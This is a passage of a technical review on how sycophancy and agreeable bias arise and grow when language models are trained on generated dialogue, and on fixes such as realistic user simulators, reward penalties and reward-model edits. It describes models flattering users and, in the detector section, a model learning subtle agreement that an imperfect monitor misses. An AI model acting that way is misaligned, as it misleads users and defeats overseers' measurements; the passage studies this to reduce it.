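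Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the bias grew more under continued training. This was true in the series with human openings, but in the series with three examples the continued model ended up less biased than the restarted one. By then, the continued model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve with four options, and it identified professions less accurately. A model that makes more mistakes about everyone can appear fairer, and simulated quarrels can likewise appear less agreeable once some of them are nonsense.

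Perplexity did not indicate a problem in either continued series. In the series with human openings, it improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the bias score rose by six points. The researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the generated biographies had become easier to predict.

### What a filter preserves

Restarting doesn't stop every kind of drift. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on generated passages for ten rounds, restarting from the same base model each round. They generated 50,000 passages per round, far more than Roe and colleagues did. They measured features of language, not attitudes, and ran every condition with five random seeds.

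Without any filter, Llama's English became steadily more regular. Regular forms rose from 62% to 87% of the verb forms tracked, as "wringed" replaced "wrung". Rare sentence patterns lost most of their variety, while common ones kept nearly all of it. Patterns that depend on the situation, such as rhetorical questions, tended to disappear after about four rounds of retraining, compared with nearly nine for basic sentence structures. Angry customers use rhetorical questions, so a quarrel might become blander even if no filter favoured politeness, but the experiment didn't measure tone.

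Guo and colleagues then compared a filter that kept a random 70% of the passages with one that kept the 70% a larger model rated most useful for answering questions, most consistent, and easiest to summarise faithfully. They tracked how regularly sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, a measure on which human text scored 0.43.

| Filter | Before retraining | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
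| None | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Quality | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The quality filter preserved this structure and slowed the loss of irregular verbs, while the random filter had no clear effect on the structure. The selection criterion therefore matters more than simply having a filter. In simulated dialogue, a filter that selects for clear information might well keep polite scenes and drop short, angry ones, because a clerk's long, polite explanation is easier to summarise than an angry "Oh, come on".

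### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in more than their results.

| Experiment | Weights at the start of each round | Selection | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, main imitation runs | Original model | None | Implanted traits | Mostly level or fading |
| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | Previous model | Newer model always preferred | Four implanted traits | Mostly growing |
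| Roe and colleagues, restarted DPO | Original model | Newer model always preferred | Implanted traits | Mostly level |
| Wang and colleagues | Not specified in the abstract | None mentioned | Political slant | Growing |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Both kinds | None | Accuracy gap between men and women | Higher, but uneven |
| Guo and colleagues | Original model | None, random or quality | Features of language | More regular |

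Whether training continued or restarted explains only part of the disagreement. Bias grew in the DPO runs that continued training and stayed level in those that restarted, but stereotypes and regular verbs increased even with restarts.

The theory of iterated learning suggests another reason. If each model drifts towards the starting model's existing tendencies, an implanted trait should fade and an existing leaning may strengthen. Ordinary models already tend to link nursing with women and use regular verb forms, but they are unlikely to talk like mystics. On this view, default agreeable bias should behave more like the stereotypes than like the implanted traits. The nearly ordinary models in Roe and colleagues' sycophancy runs are slight evidence against this view.

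The findings also depend on how each study measured change. Guo and colleagues counted features in tens of thousands of passages and could detect gradual change. Roe and colleagues used 12 questions per trait and ignored any increase below 15 points. That rule could miss an increase as large as the one in the first column of Proskurina and colleagues' results, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

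### One round can be enough

Training a model on generated text even once can change how sycophantic it is. Blank and colleagues studied this with Olmo 3, whose preference data includes many pairs that compare an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model. They asked factual questions that the models could answer, then objected to the correct answers in 11 ways. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave in 12% of the time after imitation training and 32% after DPO.

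To find the cause, the researchers trained the student only on pairs comparing a large Qwen model's answers with a small one's, and its sycophancy rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and the student had learned this difference. Across 15 students with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$).

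Nobody had implanted sycophancy in these teachers, so the result concerns a default bias in ordinary models. It also matches what Roe and colleagues found about the training method. When Olmo only imitated the preferred answers from the full set of preference data, its sycophancy rose by less than half as much as under DPO. Six other methods that contrast good answers with bad ones had at least as strong an effect as DPO.

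A search of about 260,000 pairs in the training data found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't wrongly give in to the user in any of them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also used another model to label the answers for sycophancy, but this didn't locate the source of the behaviour. Removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a detector inside the model reduced the behaviour only slightly.

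Cloud and colleagues (2025) call a related effect subliminal learning. As Roe and colleagues summarise it, a belief can pass from one model to another through training data that contain no mention of it. The next model could therefore become more agreeable even if its training text contained no flattery and no customer who gave in. Olmo's case differs a little because it depended mostly on the contrast between two sets of answers, but it shows that reading the data can't reliably rule out a transfer.

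### The simulated user's influence on the assistant

Simulated dialogue can also affect a model that isn't trained to imitate it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different user simulators. One simulator was an instruction-tuned model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. Each assistant talked to its simulator, and two judge models rewarded the assistant for good conversations.

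The researchers then recruited 283 people to write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, so the training produced no improvement that people noticed. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-playing model.

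The problem had not shown up in conversations with the role-playing simulator. In those conversations, the judges' average score for the assistant trained with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant scored only 72.9 with the realistic simulator, while the assistant trained with the realistic simulator scored 82.5. A larger role-playing model didn't clearly help, but a larger simulator trained on real messages produced a better assistant.

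Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to unrealistic behaviour by the role-playing model, which is more cooperative and predictable than people are. They measured which assistant people preferred, but not how often each assistant agreed with them. An assistant could be preferred because it was more useful or because it was more flattering, and participants' comments about a "personal" style are consistent with either explanation. The experiment shows that the role-playing model's faults can affect the next model, but it does not show that agreeableness carries over.

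### No direct test

None of these experiments both retrained models on simulated dialogue for several rounds and tracked how often the speakers agreed. Such an experiment may exist, but none is well known. Roe and colleagues measured sycophancy across rounds, but only in single answers to a user. Suh and colleagues used whole conversations with a single stage of training.

*PRISM-X* (2026) addresses the question indirectly, by tracking sycophancy turn by turn in conversations with human and simulated users. Human users became slightly more sycophantic as they talked, while simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first reply to the model and became more so. When the user was human, sycophancy on either side predicted more of it from the other side in the next turn. A more sycophantic message from a simulated user instead predicted a less sycophantic reply from the model.

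These are correlations within conversations that the models were not retrained on, but they suggest that the effect of retraining may depend on which speaker the next model imitates. A new user simulator trained on the user's lines would learn from text that is more sycophantic than what real people write, while a new assistant trained on the assistant's lines would learn from replies that grow more reserved as the user grows more effusive. If one model learned to write both speakers, as in the kettle scene, an average over the whole dialogue could hide changes in opposite directions, so an experiment would have to score the customer and the clerk separately.

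## Getting more disagreement into generated dialogue

To get more disagreement, developers who generate dialogue for training can change the model's instructions, give the speakers reasons to argue, use a different model, or check each scene and have the bad ones rewritten. They do all of this before training the next model, so mistakes are still easy to fix.

### Telling the model to be less polite

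The easiest change is to add a sentence to the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o, which was simulating the customer, to use words such as "please" and "sorry" at most once or twice in a conversation. When they reran their 18 retail tasks, the assistant's pass rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, close to the 45.2% it had achieved with American participants.

That average combines decreases for some groups with increases for others. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for participants in India and 4.2 for those in Kenya. It rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for participants in Nigeria. Differences in politeness don't explain this pattern well, because the Indian and Nigerian participants had used polite words about equally often. The method may explain some of it, because the researchers sorted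 the tasks by difficulty again after changing the prompt, and 11 of the 18 moved to a different level.

They didn't report how often the customer used polite words under the new prompt, so it isn't clear how closely GPT-4o followed it. The limit was reasonable. The human conversations lasted about 15 turns, and if customers wrote half of those, they used a polite word in one or two turns on average. But some people thank the assistant in every message and others never do, and a single limit removes that variety.

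Seshadri and colleagues also tried giving the simulated customer a name and a home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. This lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 for Kenyan ones.

### Objecting at the right moment

A politeness limit changes how customers speak but not what makes them object. Real users' objections depend on whether the assistant has challenged them, and Huang tried two ways of making GPT-6 Luna's objections depend on this too.

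The first method put three real replies in the prompt, taken from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. Luna then objected about 24% of the time, down from 27% in the main experiment and slightly closer to real users' rate. But it still objected about as often after challenges (24.0%) as after endorsements (23.5%), and three randomly chosen replies worked just as well. Huang concludes that examples teach a simulator how users talk but not when they push back.

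Three examples may be too few to teach that. Real users push back after about one challenge in five, so about half of all sets of three replies to a challenge would contain no objection ($0.795^3 \approx 0.50$), compared with 77% of sets of three replies to an endorsement. A model could hardly infer the difference between the two rates from a single prompt.

The second attempt was to instruct Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. In 360 conversations with this instruction, Luna pushed back 12 percentage points more often after challenges than after endorsements, close to the 10-point difference for real users.

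Luna achieved this by disagreeing less. Its objection rate fell from 56.6% to 41.3% when the assistant endorsed an opinion that a judge model considered wrong, because Luna corrected its own character's opinion less often. The rate barely changed (53.7% to 52.0%) when the assistant made a challenge that the judge considered wrong. Real users object far less in both situations. Luna also declined to reply in 13.1% of cases, up from 3.5%. The prompt explicitly told Luna to pay attention to the assistant's stance, so the improvement may show only that Luna follows instructions.

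### Giving the speakers a reason to argue

A developer can also leave the tone alone and give the speakers conflicting aims. In the kettle scene, the customer might need the money for rent, while the clerk knows that the manager checks every late refund. They now have something to argue about, though neither has been told to be rude. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) describes earlier simulations in which models represented factions with separate agendas, used simple social strategies and adapted their plans to what the others did.

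SocraSynth, a debate system that Edward Chang presented in 2024, assigns two models to opposite sides of a question and adds a contentiousness setting between 0 and 1. A high value makes the debaters confrontational, and a moderator lowers it later so that they look for common ground. The setting makes conflict easy to adjust, but it controls how the models argue, not how often they disagree. A value of 0.9 doesn't mean that they disagree in 90% of their turns, and no value corresponds to a known rate of disagreement between people. Debaters with assigned sides are also less free to change their minds than a customer disputing a charge, who may look at the receipt and realise that the clerk is right.

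Tsirmpas and colleagues wanted hostile discussions for testing AI facilitators, which are models that step in to keep an online discussion constructive. They gave each participant a 30% chance of being a troll with instructions to provoke the others, and didn't tell the non-trolls who the trolls were. Six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote the discussions.

The trolls were toxic as intended, but with ordinary instructions the other participants ignored them, so one hostile speaker was not enough to start a quarrel. When the researchers told participants to respond to toxic comments, toxicity among the ordinary participants rose with the number of trolls. The new instruction also raised their toxicity in conversations without trolls.

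The new instruction moved four of the six models further from the human pattern of word overlap between comments, and two closer. The team measured this overlap in each discussion and compared the spread of the scores with the spread in human discussions from Reddit. Giving participants an age, education and other background details brought all six models closer to the human pattern. This measure concerns variety of wording, so it can't show whether participants disagreed as often as people do.

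The models also spoke 97.3% of the time when they could have stayed silent. Silence is one way people decline to go along with a conversation, and giving a model a hostile role or a conflicting aim does not produce it.

### Negative characters and coherence

Replacing cheerful personas with gloomier ones can make the conversation worse. In *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Jun and Lee (2025) built profiles from short sentences that people might write about themselves. They used a sentiment classifier to sort the sentences into negative profiles ("I am bloated") and positive ones ("I also enjoy cooking"). Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then wrote about 58,000 dialogues between various pairs of characters.

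Dialogues between two negative characters scored lower for coherence than those between two positive ones, with every model and on all four automatic measures. Pairing a negative character with a positive one didn't improve coherence. The negative characters also contradicted their own profiles more often.

| Model | Contradictions, two negative characters | Contradictions, two positive characters |
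|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.6% | 7.6% |

Jun and Lee's explanation is that models overuse negative details. One character, whose profile included eating junk food and not eating green eggs, brought up junk food repeatedly and once claimed to eat anything. With positive characters, the models left out details that didn't suit the conversation.

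Human raters scored a small sample for coherence from 1 to 3. They rated the negative pairs (2.12) less coherent than the positive pairs (2.30), but not clearly worse than ordinary mixed profiles (2.01). The negative profiles also described unhappy people rather than quarrelsome ones, and someone who dislikes being short may still agree with everybody. The study is a reason for caution about forcing negativity into a character, but it is weaker evidence about characters who have a reason to refuse something.

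Changing how the dialogue is generated can avoid some of the damage. Jun and Lee had usually asked a model to write the whole dialogue at once from both profiles. When a small Llama model instead wrote one turn at a time and was given only the current speaker's profile, contradictions fell from 15.0% to 7.9%, and to 6.1% when the researchers also put neutral and negative details first and asked the model to take care with them. A small Qwen model improved less at first, because the second speaker tended to adopt the first speaker's interests. This resembles the echoing between model-written clients and responders, and suggests that giving the model one profile at a time doesn't fully keep the speakers distinct.

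### Training a model to be the customer

Developers can train a model on real customers' messages instead of telling an assistant to behave like a customer. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this with customer-service conversations from a Chinese mobile app, covering businesses such as healthcare and car services. A conversation was a success for the business if the customer left contact details.

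Real conversations show what customers wrote but not how their interest changed. The team therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give every customer message a score from 0 to 5, where 0 meant leaving without a word, 1 an explicit refusal and 5 handing over contact details. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned to imitate the customers' messages and scores. It then held whole conversations with a fixed assistant and earned rewards for resembling the real customer in the same situation. Half of the reward depended on ending at the same score, and another 30% on following a similar path:

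$$R_{\text{path}} = \exp\left[-\frac{D + |\hat{T} - T|}{T}\right]$$

Here $T$ and $\hat{T}$ are the numbers of real and simulated customer turns, and $D$ is the total difference between the two sequences of scores after an alignment that allows one to move more slowly than the other. (A simulated customer whose score hardly changes gets only a fifth of this reward.)

Suppose a real customer's interest goes 3, 2, 1. A simulated customer who goes 3, 3, 2, 1 loses interest in the same way but takes an extra turn, so $D$ is 0 and the reward is $e^{-1/3}$, or about 0.72. One who goes 3, 4, 5 has a $D$ of 6 and gets a reward of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. The reward thus favours the decision the real customer made, whether refusal or acceptance.

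In the test conversations, 51.2% of real customers left their details. The team had balanced the test set, so this isn't the natural rate for the app.

| Simulated customer | Left contact details | Same outcome as the real customer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 5.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 36.7% | 53.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, prompted | 79.7% | 58.4% |
| TRACER, imitation only | 12.2% | 57.6% |
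| TRACER, full training | 50.5% | 79.2% |

People who compared the conversations found the prompted customers excessively cooperative and too ready with information, yet eight of the nine prompted models were too reluctant to leave their details. A simulated customer can evidently be pleasant in every message and still withhold the details the business wants. Adding more refusals would therefore have made most of these simulators worse.

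Imitation alone also corrected the style of the dialogue before the decisions made in it. When annotators compared a real and a simulated conversation side by side, they identified the simulated one over 98% of the time if it came from a general-purpose model, but only 61.8% of the time if it came from the imitation-only version. That version still gave its details far too rarely. After the full training, annotators did no better than guessing (49.5%).

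TRACER's overall rate nearly matched the real one, but its errors were larger in particular situations. The team sorted the test conversations into 762 groups of similar customers dealing with the same business. Within a group, the simulated and real rates differed by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 42 to 47 points for the prompted models. The groups contained only about five conversations each, so chance accounts for some of TRACER's error. The method also needs thousands of real conversations, and its rewards depend on how Claude interprets what customers wanted.

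### Mixing models

Where real conversations are scarce, base models may also add variety, since their messages in some human roles resembled people's more closely than tuned models' did. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) cites work by Zhu and colleagues that combined base and instruction-tuned models to make generated data more varied. In a dialogue, a base model could write the customer's lines while a tuned model wrote the clerk's. However, base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the one writing the customer's lines may not stick to the scenario.

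Mixing several assistants is easier but seems to achieve less. Schaffelder and Gatt trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from one model, from four models of similar size, or from people. They used perplexity to measure how unpredictable the trained models' answers were to the original Llama. The original model's own answers scored 1.30. Training on one model's answers lowered this to 1.26, while training on four models' answers raised it to 1.38 and training on human answers raised it to 2.68. Using four models prevented the narrowing caused by using one, but it raised perplexity only about 6% as much as human answers did.

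These were answers to questions, and nobody scored them for agreement. If all four models lean towards agreeing, mixing their outputs could vary the wording without reducing the agreement.

### Checking and rewriting

Another approach is to make the model try again when it gets a scene wrong, as it often will. Han, Koh and colleagues (2024) did this in *PSYDIAL* to write Korean conversations between extraverts and introverts. ChatGPT received a personality for each speaker, chose a suitable sentence from a profile as the topic, and wrote the dialogue. It then checked whether the dialogue matched the profile and the two personalities and used informal speech. If a dialogue failed on personality, ChatGPT wrote it again from the same profile, up to three times.

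Of 4,000 attempts, 1,051 failed because no sentence in the profile suited the assigned personality. Another 208 failed the personality check. The first rewrite fixed 138 of these, the second 37 of the remaining 67, and the third 13 of the last 30. The success rate fell with each rewrite, presumably because the hardest cases were left.

The check was less reliable when both speakers were extraverts, because ChatGPT tended to label the slightly quieter one an introvert. A check for disagreement might similarly label the less stubborn of two stubborn speakers agreeable and wrongly reject their dialogue. The final PSYDIAL collection still had similar numbers of all four pairings, so the mislabeling didn't noticeably unbalance it.

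PSYDIAL didn't select for agreement, but the same loop could add or remove it, depending on the question used in the check. Suppose people argue in 60 of 100 kettle scenes, and a developer assigns 60 arguments in advance. The model always accepts the refusal when told to, but argues only half the time when told to argue. The first drafts therefore contain 30 arguments.

Checking each scene for its assigned outcome and rewriting the failures raises the number of arguments to 45, then about 52, then about 56, approaching 60. If scenes instead pass only when the conversation ends well, the arguments fail, and rewriting them from the same instructions reduces their number to 15, then about 8, then about 4. Discarding the failures under the first check, without rewriting them, would leave 30 arguments among 70 scenes, or 43%, because it removes the scenes that are hard to write.

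Even the first check is only as reliable as its judge. If the same model writes and checks the scenes, it may count "I'm a little disappointed, but I understand" as an argument. It may also not learn to write restrained disagreement, since a customer who shouts passes more easily than one who mutters and leaves. People should read some of the scenes that pass and some that fail.

### Why a quota isn't enough

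Requiring a fixed share of generated dialogues to contain an argument can match the human average but be wrong for each kind of scene. Suppose 60% of customers argue when a clerk refuses a refund, but only 5% argue when the clerk says the shop is about to close. In a collection with equal numbers of both scenes, 32.5% of customers argue. A developer who applied that quota to each kind of scene would match the overall rate, but far too few customers would argue about refunds and too many would argue about closing time.

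The same goes for hostile roles. If each of five participants has a 30% chance of being a troll, 83% of discussions will contain at least one ($1 - 0.7^5$). That may be useful for testing a facilitator, but it would be unrealistic for a gardening forum.

The better target is the range of what people do in the particular situation, including how often they argue, what sets them off, and how often they give in or leave. Developers can estimate this from real conversations, assign outcomes to scenes in those proportions, and compare the finished scenes with real conversations they held back. For some situations, the comparison will show that the scenes need less disagreement, as they did when Luna kept correcting opinions it was supposed to hold. Where no human conversations exist, any rate of disagreement is a guess, and developers should label the data accordingly.

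## Correcting the training signal and limiting reuse

Realistic dialogue won't prevent agreeable bias if a later stage of training rewards agreement. Developers can also change the examples a model learns from, the scores its answers receive, or the outputs they reuse in the next round of training.

### Making the user's opinion irrelevant

Wei and colleagues suspected that their models treated users' opinions as instructions, so they wrote training examples in which the user's opinion did not predict the correct answer. They took labelled texts from 17 public collections, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and turned each one into a true or false claim. One false claim was that "this movie is great" does not express positive sentiment. An invented professor then agreed or disagreed with the claim and asked for the model's view.

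| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Professor agrees with it | Model should agree | Model should disagree |
| Professor disagrees with it | Model should agree | Model should disagree |

A model that always agreed with the professor would get half of these examples right, as would one that always disagreed. Training on them therefore doesn't reward a model for disagreeing by default.

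Before training, the researchers showed each model the claims without the professor's opinion and removed any that it misclassified. If a model can't classify claims as true or false, the correct answers are effectively random to it, and training may teach it to guess whenever a user states a view. Adding this filter changed the 62-billion-parameter model's behavior from erratic to almost perfect.

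After a short extra training stage, the Flan-PaLM models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer. The smallest model's 8.8% reduction reversed about a third of the increase that instruction tuning had caused. The larger models also rejected false sums nearly every time, even when a professor endorsed them. The smallest model began accepting all of them, perhaps because it had too little knowledge of the original claims for the filter to work.

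The training had little effect on general ability. Benchmark scores changed by −1.6 to +0.6 percentage points, which is within the range that the same amount of ordinary tuning produced. But training for more than about 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again. Sycophancy fell most on tests worded like the training examples, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

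All of the sums were false, so a model that had learned to reject every sum would have received a perfect score. Wei and colleagues considered adding true sums, but their models often failed to recognise them as true even when no user had given an opinion.

### Adding flattery to the worse answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the comparisons used to train reward models. They took pairs in which neither response was sycophantic and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to be sycophantic. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen response over the rewritten one. They did the same for long-windedness, jargon, vagueness and list formatting, and added ordinary comparisons to keep the data varied.

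Averaged over the five faults, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. Vagueness and jargon accounted for most of the improvement, but disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The researchers attribute the rise to overcorrection. Their reward models had already chosen sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did, so the correction moved them further from human preferences. The rise amounts to about four questions in a hundred, so it could also be partly due to chance.

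Unlike Wei and colleagues' examples, the new examples always put sycophancy in the losing answer, which trains a reward model to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. To train the model to ignore it instead, developers could add the same flattery to the winning answer in an equal number of pairs. This would suit only praise and warmth, since false agreement does make an answer worse.

### The smallest penalty that stops growth

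Developers can also leave the comparisons alone and subtract something from the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest subtraction that would stop preference training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. They replace the reward $r(y)$ with

$$r(y) - \lambda A(y)$$

As before, $A$ is 1 if the response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, $p$ is the share that agreed before training, $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting responses. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the share after training is

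$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda}}{p\,m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This equals $p$ when $m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$. When $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, training already reduces agreement, and this expression would be negative, which would mean paying the model to agree. The penalty is therefore

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

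In the earlier example, a model endorsed a false belief in 60% of its responses, and $m_1/m_0$ was 1.5. Ordinary preference training raised the share to 69.2%. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405, which keeps the share at 60%.

Every agreeing response loses the same amount of reward, so a clear correction still scores higher than a muddled one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all the ways to keep agreement from rising, this penalty produces the model closest to the one ordinary training would produce.

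The right penalty can depend on the strength of training, $\beta$. Suppose again that every agreeing response earns 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and the other 10% earn 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.37. With $\beta = 1$, it is zero, because the few corrections that earn 5 are enough to make training favor correction over agreement.

The penalty stops growth but leaves the starting model's own bias, so a model that endorsed the false belief 60% of the time still does. Lowering the share to some target $q$ takes a larger penalty:

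$$\lambda_q = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\cdot\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}\right)$$

For a target of 10% in the same example, the penalty is $\ln 20.25$, or about 3.0, more than seven times the penalty that keeps the share constant. A penalty that large would outweigh many of the other differences in reward between responses.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be too slow, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty that keeps *average* agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts without raising the average. Suppose agreement starts at 60% on two equally common kinds of prompt, and training multiplies its odds by 1.5 on one kind and divides them by 1.5 on the other. Agreement rises to 69.2% on the first and falls to 50% on the second. The average is 59.6%, so the rule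 requires no penalty. This could easily happen in practice, because the reward models they tested favoured agreement on only about 30–40% of prompts.

### When the detector misses some agreement

To apply the penalty, developers need to detect which responses agree with the user. They could use another language model to judge this, or train a small classifier on the responses or on the model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

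Suppose a detector catches blunt agreement, such as "You're right, it's sixty days", but misses subtle agreement, such as "Sixty days gives you plenty of time". Blunt agreement makes up 80% of agreeing responses at the start. With a penalty of 0.405, the odds of blunt agreement against correction stay constant, while the odds of subtle agreement against correction grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. After four rounds, total agreement has risen from 60% to 73.1%, but the detector shows a fall from 48% to 32.3% because it measures only blunt agreement. Developers should therefore check the results with people or with a second detector that was not used in training.

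Because the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, developers also need to know whether it is. They know this for questions with known answers, but for those they could simply reward correct answers. Sycophancy is harder to avoid in advice about a quarrel or a business plan, and there may be no agreed way to label the user's belief false in those cases. If developers instead penalised all agreement, the model would also learn to avoid agreeing with users who were right.

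Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several answers. It is still unclear whether the minimal penalty would preserve more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### Removing agreement from the reward model

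A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, its activations, before it calculates a score. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tried to remove the part of these activations that represented agreement. They gave reward models questions with an answer suggested by the user, then compared the average activations for responses that accepted the suggestion with those for responses that didn't. The difference gave a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. From the activations $\mathbf{h}$ for any response, they then subtracted the component in that direction:

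$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If $\mathbf{h}$ were (3, 4) and $\mathbf{p}$ were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4), and the score could no longer depend on the first number.

The same method worked well for a bias against long answers. One reward model preferred the correct solution to a maths problem 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was wordy. After the researchers removed the length direction, these rates rose to 81.9% and 75.5%.

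To measure sycophancy, the researchers tested five reward models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often each model switched from a correct choice when the user suggested a wrong answer, and how often it switched from a wrong choice when the user suggested the correct one. The results varied.

| Reward model | Questions | Followed a wrong suggestion: before → after | Followed a correct suggestion: before → after |
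|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | BIG-bench (mixed tasks) | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | GSM8K (school maths) | 59.6% → 42.2% | 69.1% → 24.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | MMLU (academic subjects) | 23.9% → 22.3% | 43.4% → 38.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | MMLU | 34.6% → 35.9% | 35.5% → 37.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

Models followed wrong suggestions less often in 17 of the 20 combinations, although some of the reductions were too small to rule out chance. They also followed correct suggestions less often in 18 of the 20. Some of this loss may be acceptable, since a reward model that completely ignored users' suggestions would follow neither kind. But on maths, the AllenAI model followed more wrong suggestions and far fewer correct ones.

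Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with information the reward models need. Their choice of direction may have made this worse. They built it by comparing agreement with disagreement, whether or not the user was right, so removing it probably affects both genuine and sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate patterns for the two in chat models, so removing a direction for sycophantic agreement alone might do less damage.

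Finding one in a reward model could be difficult, though. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations to tell harmful from helpful agreement, and these scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also didn't train chat models with the edited reward models, so the effect on sycophancy in actual answers is unknown.

### Fewer rounds in a row

Even a small remaining bias in the reward can build up if each round of preference training starts from the previous round's model. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting such continual training, since restarting from an earlier model removed most of the growth of implanted traits in their preference experiments. Developers who restart can still use the comparisons collected over several rounds by training the earlier model on all of them together, though any bias that model already had will remain.

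If restarting is too expensive, developers can cap the number of consecutive rounds. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of agreement by $k$, and the developers will tolerate a rise from $p$ to $q$. The number of rounds they can run is at most

$$n = \frac{1}{\ln k}\ln\left(\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}\right)$$

If $k = 1.1$ and agreement starts at 60% with a limit of 65%, the formula gives 2.2 rounds, so developers should stop after two. In practice $k$ will vary between rounds, so they would need to measure agreement after each one rather than rely on the first estimate.

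### Keeping human text in the mixture

Restarts don't change what the training data contains. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models' prediction errors kept growing when each round's generated data replaced the earlier data, but stayed bounded when it was added to the earlier data, including the original human data.

Later work found less encouraging results under other conditions. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan and colleagues let data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample, and performance declined slowly. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues showed theoretically that even a small share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

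These studies tested quality by measuring how well models predict real data. A model can score well on this test and still become more agreeable. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that political bias grew even when they prevented collapse. The kettle example shows how accumulation can keep quality steady while letting a selected bias grow.

Suppose again that people accept the clerk's refusal in 40% of scenes, the first model's customers accept in 60%, and a filter multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.5. The training set starts with one batch of human scenes. Every round adds an equally large batch of generated and filtered scenes, and each new model reproduces the whole collection exactly. If $g(p)$ is the share of acceptances in a batch after filtering, the model in round $t$ has the share

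$$p_t = \frac{0.4 + g(p_0) + g(p_1) + \dots + g(p_{t-1})}{t+1}, \qquad g(p) = \frac{1.5\,p}{1+0.5\,p}$$

The share falls to 54.6% in the first round, because half of the collection is human. It rises to 57.9%, 60.2% and 62.1% in the next three rounds and reaches 68.4% by the tenth, when the human scenes make up only one eleventh of the collection. Without the filter, the share would drop to 50% in the first round and stay there.

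Accumulation therefore slows the growth of this bias but doesn't stop it. Adding enough new human scenes in every round to keep them at half of the training data would bring the share to 50% and hold it there. To contain a selected bias, developers need to maintain the *proportion* of human text, not just keep the original files.

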